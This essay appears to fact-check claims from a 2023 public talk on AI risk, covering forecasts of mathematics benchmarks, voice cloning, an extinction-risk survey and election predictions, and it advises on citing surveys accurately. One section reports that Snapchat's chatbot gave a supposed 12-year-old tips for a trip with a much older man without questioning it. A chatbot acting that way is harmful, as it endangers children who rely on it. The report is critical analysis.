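The test was MATH, on which the best score in August 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025, but the score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent. A forecaster commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* complained that the website's settings could make people's ranges too narrow, but thought the MATH result would very likely have been a big surprise anyway.

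Raskin was selective, though. The forecasters had answered four questions, and their prediction for MATH was the least accurate. On a test of recognising deliberately altered images, AI did slightly worse than they had predicted. Harris also called them "the experts", but they were experts in forecasting rather than in AI.

Raskin then predicted that AI would probably reach expert level on these tests within the year, and might score 100 percent. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the best MATH score in mid-2023 fell within the range the forecasters had given. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8 percent, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is above the 90 percent that the organisers of the 2021 forecasts had used as expert level, but it came later than Raskin expected.

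Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, and an actual result of 40.7. Forecasters were also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but far too low on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and AI scored 82.

Even so, listeners who came away from the talk expecting AI to progress rapidly in mathematics were right. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing research problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath.

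### Three seconds of audio

Raskin said new technology could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, and played a clip in which a computer took over from a real speaker partway through. The claim was accurate. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers had described a system called VALL-E that could do this, although they had not released it to the public.

He imagined a scammer calling a child to record a few words, then using the child's voice to ask a parent for a social security number. He said people had started running such scams while he and Harris were preparing the talk. The danger was real however many seconds of audio it took to copy a voice, since many people have posted much longer recordings of themselves online.

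But Raskin also said that 2023 was the year "all content-based verification breaks", meaning any check that relies on how someone looks or sounds. Harris compared it to unlocking every door in society at once. Voice cloning makes phone calls less trustworthy, but a call can still be genuine, and a bank can ask for a password or call the customer back. "Breaks" would have been fair if the speakers had meant that nobody should rely on a voice alone, but they made the much stronger claim that this kind of verification "just does not work".

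The harm from voice-cloning scams is also hard to measure, because victims often can't tell whether the caller used a cloned voice or just acted upset convincingly.

### Snapchat and the supposed 13-year-old

Raskin said he took his screenshots of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, on the day of the talk. Besides giving the advice about candles and music, the chatbot told the supposed child to wait until ready and to practise safe sex, but it never questioned the trip or the much older man.

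Raskin told the audience he was pretending to be 13, but in the conversation the child's 13th birthday would fall during the upcoming trip. The fictional child was therefore 12, below Snapchat's minimum age.

Raskin's single conversation with the chatbot was good evidence that it could fail badly, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot failed or whether different wording would have changed its answers. According to the Singju Post, Harris also told the audience that Snapchat had about 100 million users under 25, which made it sound as though all of them already had the chatbot. Snap offered it only to paying subscribers until April 2023, when it began giving it to everyone.

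Harris exaggerated the chatbot's reach, but his claim became accurate about six weeks later. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI's alleged risks to young users to the Justice Department. The referral doesn't prove that the company broke the law, but it shows that regulators took the speakers' concern seriously.

### Thirty to one

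Harris described a "30 to one gap" between people building AI and people working on its safety, but he didn't say whom he was counting, and the ratio depends almost entirely on that. Someone who makes a chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice could count as a safety researcher, a developer or both.

The University College London team's list of 165,226 authors allows a rough check of the ratio. If everyone on it worked on either building AI or making it safe, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean more than 5,000 safety researchers. If only a few hundred worked on safety, the ratio would be hundreds to one. Harris may have been thinking only of the leading companies, where far fewer people build AI.

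The number is therefore unsupported rather than wrong, and it could easily have understated the imbalance. It also conflicts with Harris's earlier claim in the talk that there was "no research" on how to keep models aligned with human aims in the longer term, because some of the safety researchers in his ratio were working on that.

### The last human election

Raskin claimed that "2024 will be the last human election." He explained that people would still run for office, as figureheads, but that whoever had more computing power would win. He said AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population, and run bots that spent years building relationships with voters to persuade them.

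The claim that 2024 would be the last human election was a forecast, so nobody could have checked it in 2023. The first American presidential election after 2024 is in 2028, and it may not settle the matter, because a campaign with more computing power will probably also have more money, staff and data, all of which helped candidates before ChatGPT. Raskin himself said that one could argue the change had begun in 2012 or 2016, when campaigns started testing messages on voters. If so, the talk had little reason to single out 2024.

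AI did play a part in the 2024 campaign. In January, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The speakers had warned about calls like these, but a political consultant had arranged them, using AI for an old kind of deception, and Biden won the primary anyway. That is very different from computing power deciding who wins. The claim was reasonable as a warning about manipulation but badly overstated as a description of 2024.

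### Which way the errors lean

| Claim | In March 2023 | Since then | Direction of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities appear suddenly | Accurate as a report of the research | Partly borne out | Slightly alarming |
| Theory of mind of a nine-year-old | Overstated | Models pass simple tests, less often harder ones | Alarming |
| Self-taught chemistry | Wrong | Concern about models' knowledge partly borne out | Alarming |
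| Forecasters underestimated mathematics | Accurate, but selective | Rapid progress borne out | Alarming |
| Voice cloning from three seconds | Accurate, but its effects overstated | Misuse borne out | Alarming |
| Snapchat's chatbot | Accurate, but its reach overstated | Borne out | Alarming |
| 30 builders for each safety researcher | Unsupported | Still depends on whom one counts | Possibly reassuring |
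| 2024 as the last human election | Overstated | Not yet tested | Alarming |

Weiss-Blatt is right that there is a pattern in the errors. They clearly lean towards alarm, and the only possible exception is the ratio, which Harris probably didn't intend to be reassuring.

The speakers may not have meant to deceive anyone. They were collecting the most surprising results they could find, often within weeks of publication, and Raskin joked that they had to update the talk every day. Surprising new results are more likely than others to look less impressive after critics examine them, as happened with Kosinski's result and the arithmetic example. But haste doesn't explain everything, because Ullman's reply was already public and the chemists had never claimed that their model taught itself.

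The defenders are also right that models became much better at mathematics and that chatbots for children became a concern for regulators. But "AI will improve quickly and cause trouble" is a much easier prediction to get right than the ones the speakers made, and predicting the direction of progress correctly doesn't excuse a false statement about what a model could already do.

These errors are a good reason to check anything the speakers paraphrased, including the survey, but not to reject the survey itself. Its respondents answered in the summer of 2022, before Harris and Raskin began preparing the talk, and AI Impacts had published the data, so readers can check the responses without relying on the speakers. The claims the talk got right, such as its warning about Snapchat, don't support the extinction figure either.

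## How to cite an expert survey in a public warning

Harris's mistakes with the survey are easy to make. People who think AI is overhyped have made similar ones, and so have reporters with no obvious side in the argument. A few extra words would have prevented most of these mistakes.

### Count the people who answered

Anyone citing a survey should give the number of people who answered the question, which may be far smaller than the number who took the survey. The Times essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin gave "over 700", but 162 people answered the question.

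A statistic that sceptics liked was misreported in the same way. In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that an MIT study had found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the figure contributed to a fall in technology shares and was often cited as evidence that AI is overhyped. In February 2026, he compared the coverage with the report. Fortune, which made the figure famous, had described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report was based on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

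The 95 percent figure was also calculated from the wrong group. By Wiblin's reading, 20 percent of the organisations had piloted a custom AI tool and 5 percent had used one successfully, so about one pilot in four succeeded. The headline figure included the 80 percent that had never run a pilot as failures. Sundin's "4 percent response rate" for the control question is also calculated from the wrong group.

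The corrected figure isn't reliable either. Wiblin thinks the 5 percent comes from the 52 interviews. If so, only about ten organisations had run a pilot, and two or three had succeeded.

Journalists are only partly to blame, since the MIT report itself referred to a 95 percent failure rate. AI Impacts made a similar but milder mistake when it put the control question under a heading that mentioned only extinction. Anyone quoting a survey number in public should read the question and the table of results, because even the people who ran the survey may have summarised them badly.

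### Keep the question's words and report every version

The talk's most serious omission was disempowerment. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says that leaving it out may mislead people more than they would expect, because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind. A listener who hears "extinct" might imagine an engineered virus, while someone who hears "permanently powerless" might imagine governments and companies handing over decisions until they can't take them back. These dangers call for different laws, so the omission could affect what legislators do as well as how frightened they feel.

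Writers and speakers should give both of the 2022 medians, 5 and 10 percent, if they have room. If they have room for only one, they should use 5 percent, which would have suited the airplane comparison just as well. Anyone who prefers the 10 percent figure because it concerns loss of control needs to add that a more general question produced a lower number.

### Medians, means and shares

The median (the middle answer) and the mean (the average) can be very different. In *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, an article for the news site IFLScience, Felton (2024) reported the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent as the "mean prediction". The mean for the general extinction question was 16.2 percent, more than three times as high. Felton described the question more carefully than Harris did, because he included the words about disempowerment,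 but he was less careful in reporting the answer.

One very high answer can raise a survey's mean without affecting its median. If five researchers answer 0, 2, 5, 10 and 63 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16, about three times as high. Writers can then choose the figure that suits their case, since a campaigner could truthfully cite the average and a sceptic the typical researcher's answer. Readers need to know which figure they are getting, and ideally they should see both.

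Semafor confused a probability with a share of people. Its technology editor's September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* originally said that 5 percent of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction. The corrected version, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), says that nearly 3,000 experts gave a median response of 5 percent.

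This is the mistake Grace warned about in March 2023. If 5 percent of the researchers had been certain of extinction and the rest had ruled it out, the median would have been zero. Semafor's original wording made concern about extinction sound like a fringe opinion, although at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more. Sundin's summary of the claim he was checking, "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", makes the same mistake but overstates the researchers' concern.

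Albergotti's corrected sentence still mentions only extinction. Whoever fixed the statistic evidently didn't go back to the wording of the question.

### Let people find the question

A speaker can put a survey's name on the slide without taking time to discuss it, but Harris and Raskin didn't include the name on theirs. A link like the one under the Center's video helps, but people also need to know which question to look for, or they may check the wrong one, as Kara Swisher may have done.

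The MIT report was much harder to check. Wiblin found that when the Fortune story spread, the link to the report led to a form asking for readers' personal details and how they planned to use the technology it promoted. Journalists who repeated the 95 percent figure therefore had no public document to compare it with. A writer who can't get the methods and results should say so, or leave the number out.

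### The sentence rewritten

Harris could have described the 2022 survey accurately in March 2023 using only what AI Impacts had already published. On a stage he might have said:

> In a survey last summer, most of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI will leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless.

This wording adds seven words to what he said, or about three seconds of speech. It restores the mention of disempowerment, limits the claim to people who answered, and uses the number that both questions support. But it omits the reference to control, and it still doesn't tell the audience how few people answered or where AI Impacts found them.

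An op-ed has room for those details:

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. Of the 149 who answered a question about AI in general, at least half put the chance at 5 percent or more. Of the 162 who answered one about humans failing to control AI, half put it at 10 percent or more.

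This version shows readers that the samples were small and that the wording mattered. It avoids the word "median", which many of them wouldn't know. But it leaves out the response rate, so they can't tell how many of the people invited never replied.

Legislators need a version that their staff can defend when an opponent checks it:

AI Impacts invited about 4,271 NeurIPS and ICML authors to take a survey in 2022, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded. It assigned the questions about extinction at random. One question asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer from 162 people was 10 percent. Another asked about the same outcomes from AI advances in general, and the median answer from 149 people was 5 percent. The answers varied widely and were rough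 opinions about machines that don't exist yet. Neither question set a deadline or separated extinction from disempowerment, and researchers who didn't respond may think differently.

This paragraph is forgettable and would have slowed the talk badly. But a senator who relied on it would be in a better position than Chris Murphy was when researchers objected to his post about chemistry.

| | The talk | Stage | Op-ed | Briefing |
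|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the survey's publisher | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number who answered the question | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disempowerment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Figure | 10% | 5% | Both | Both |
| Response rate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lack of a deadline | No | No | No | Yes |

Someone giving the talk today should use the 2023 results instead, because more people answered each question. The stage version would hardly change.

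### Do qualifiers blunt a warning?

An advocate could object that people ignore carefully qualified warnings, and that if the danger is real, a slightly inaccurate sentence that moves people may do more good than an accurate one that doesn't. Researchers have tested parts of this objection, mostly with topics less frightening than extinction.

Admitting uncertainty does little damage to trust if the speaker gives a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes a first experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range around it, and others saw the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in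 the figure was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement. The range made no difference to trust in the people who wrote the report, while the vague statement lowered it slightly.

The team then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They thought the figure was less certain than other readers did, but they didn't trust it or the statisticians any less. AI Impacts, which published the extinction survey, knows this research, and its *Paper Summary* concludes that it is fine to give the public uncertainty in numerical form.

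Statisticians can measure unemployment, though, while the extinction figure is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a study closer to Harris's case, which asked 2,309 people in Britain about current or projected COVID-19 deaths. A numerical range had little effect on trust whether the deaths were current or projected, and vague statements again reduced trust more.

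*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the newest overview, combines 28 studies and finds that communicating uncertainty has no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of them found no effect. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they are weaker evidence about a well-known campaigner whom the audience already likes or dislikes.

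But advocates want to persuade people as well as keep their trust, and the objection has more support when it comes to persuasion. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues gave people in Britain either a persuasive text about nuclear power plants or a balanced one that covered risks and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive one expressed stronger support for nuclear power. A similar experiment with COVID-19 vaccines found no difference in people's intention to get vaccinated.

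Other results also favour the advocate. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, people were less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 after reading how uncertain the benefit was. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that people trust evidence less, and use it less in decisions, when it is labelled as being of low or uncertain quality. Stating the 17 percent response rate could have the same effect. The briefing version may therefore weaken the warning, but people should give less weight to evidence that has weaknesses.

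Disagreement among experts may be even harder to admit. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*) report that audiences often react badly to expert disagreement, and suggest that health officials present a shared position where they agree. AI researchers don't agree about extinction, so it would be dishonest to present them as united.

Qualifiers may also reduce how far a message travels. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to rate the certainty of more than two million tweets about research findings. People shared the uncertain ones less, and an experiment produced the same pattern. However, the tweets rated most uncertain were full of words like "may" and "suggests". The stage version of Harris's sentence contains no such words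 and is as firm as his original, though it describes a different finding.

News editors seem less put off by caveats than Twitter users. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* examined press releases that made causal claims from correlational studies. Of those with a caveat, 63 percent led to news coverage, compared with 47 percent of those without one. The caveats may not have caused the difference, but *Claims of causality in health news* reports a randomised trial in which adding caveats made no significant difference to coverage. Many releases in the comparison group already contained caveats, which made an effect harder to detect. An earlier study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, found no evidence that exaggerated releases were more likely to get into the news.

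The advocate's objection also applies only to people's first reaction to the warning. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60 percent effective, and the other heard "between 50% and 70%" and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After both learned that the real figure was nearer 40 percent, the group given the single figure lost more trust and more willingness to get vaccinated.

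Harris's listeners could have a similar experience if they looked up the survey. Participants in the vaccine experiment learned only that an official's estimate had been too high. Learning that a speaker misdescribed a source probably does more harm, though the experiment didn't test that.

The objection is partly right. A full account of the survey's weaknesses would probably make a warning less persuasive, and hedging would probably make people less likely to share it. But the worst errors in the talk and the essay could have been fixed without making either sound unsure, by adding "or permanently powerless" and replacing "over 700" with "162".

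### Correct errors where people saw them

Semafor put its correction at the end of the same article and explained what it had said and what the survey had found. The Times and the Center for Humane Technology appear not to have corrected their versions, and Wiblin says Fortune never corrected the sample size it reported.

News organisations do have a reason to keep quiet. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which Americans saw a mock Twitter feed with a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Some later saw a tweet in which the CBC retracted the story, and others saw a tweet in which a critic questioned it. Among those who saw neither tweet, 63 percent believed the story, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the critic's tweet and 19 percent of those who saw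 the retraction.

The retraction lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. But silence wouldn't have fully protected the broadcaster, because the critic's tweet alone lowered trust by 0.06 points. Relative to how much answers normally vary, the retraction improved accuracy more than seven times as much as it lowered trust.

This suggests that the Center could do far more to correct the extinction claim than Melanie Mitchell, Sundin or Weiss-Blatt could. But the experiment covered only one story, from an outlet few participants knew well, and the critic questioned the story's source without calling the story false. A blunter fact-check might have worked better. In an article for Nieman Lab, the research team argued that journalists should correct their mistakes even though doing so hurts their credibility in the short term.

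One source's serious mistake didn't increase trust in its competitors in *Is trust a zero-sum game?* (Dawson, Bista and Wilson, 2025), a study relevant to any advocates who worry that admitting an error would help the other side. Its 2,951 participants read about a health authority, an alternative news outlet or a neutral source making the mistake. The source at fault lost trust, and in several cases trust in all the sources fell. If warnings about AI work the same way, a misquoted survey could also reduce trust in the people who ran it.

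A correction helps only the people who see it, so the Center should put a note about disempowerment at the top of its video description and another beside the original claim on the podcast page.
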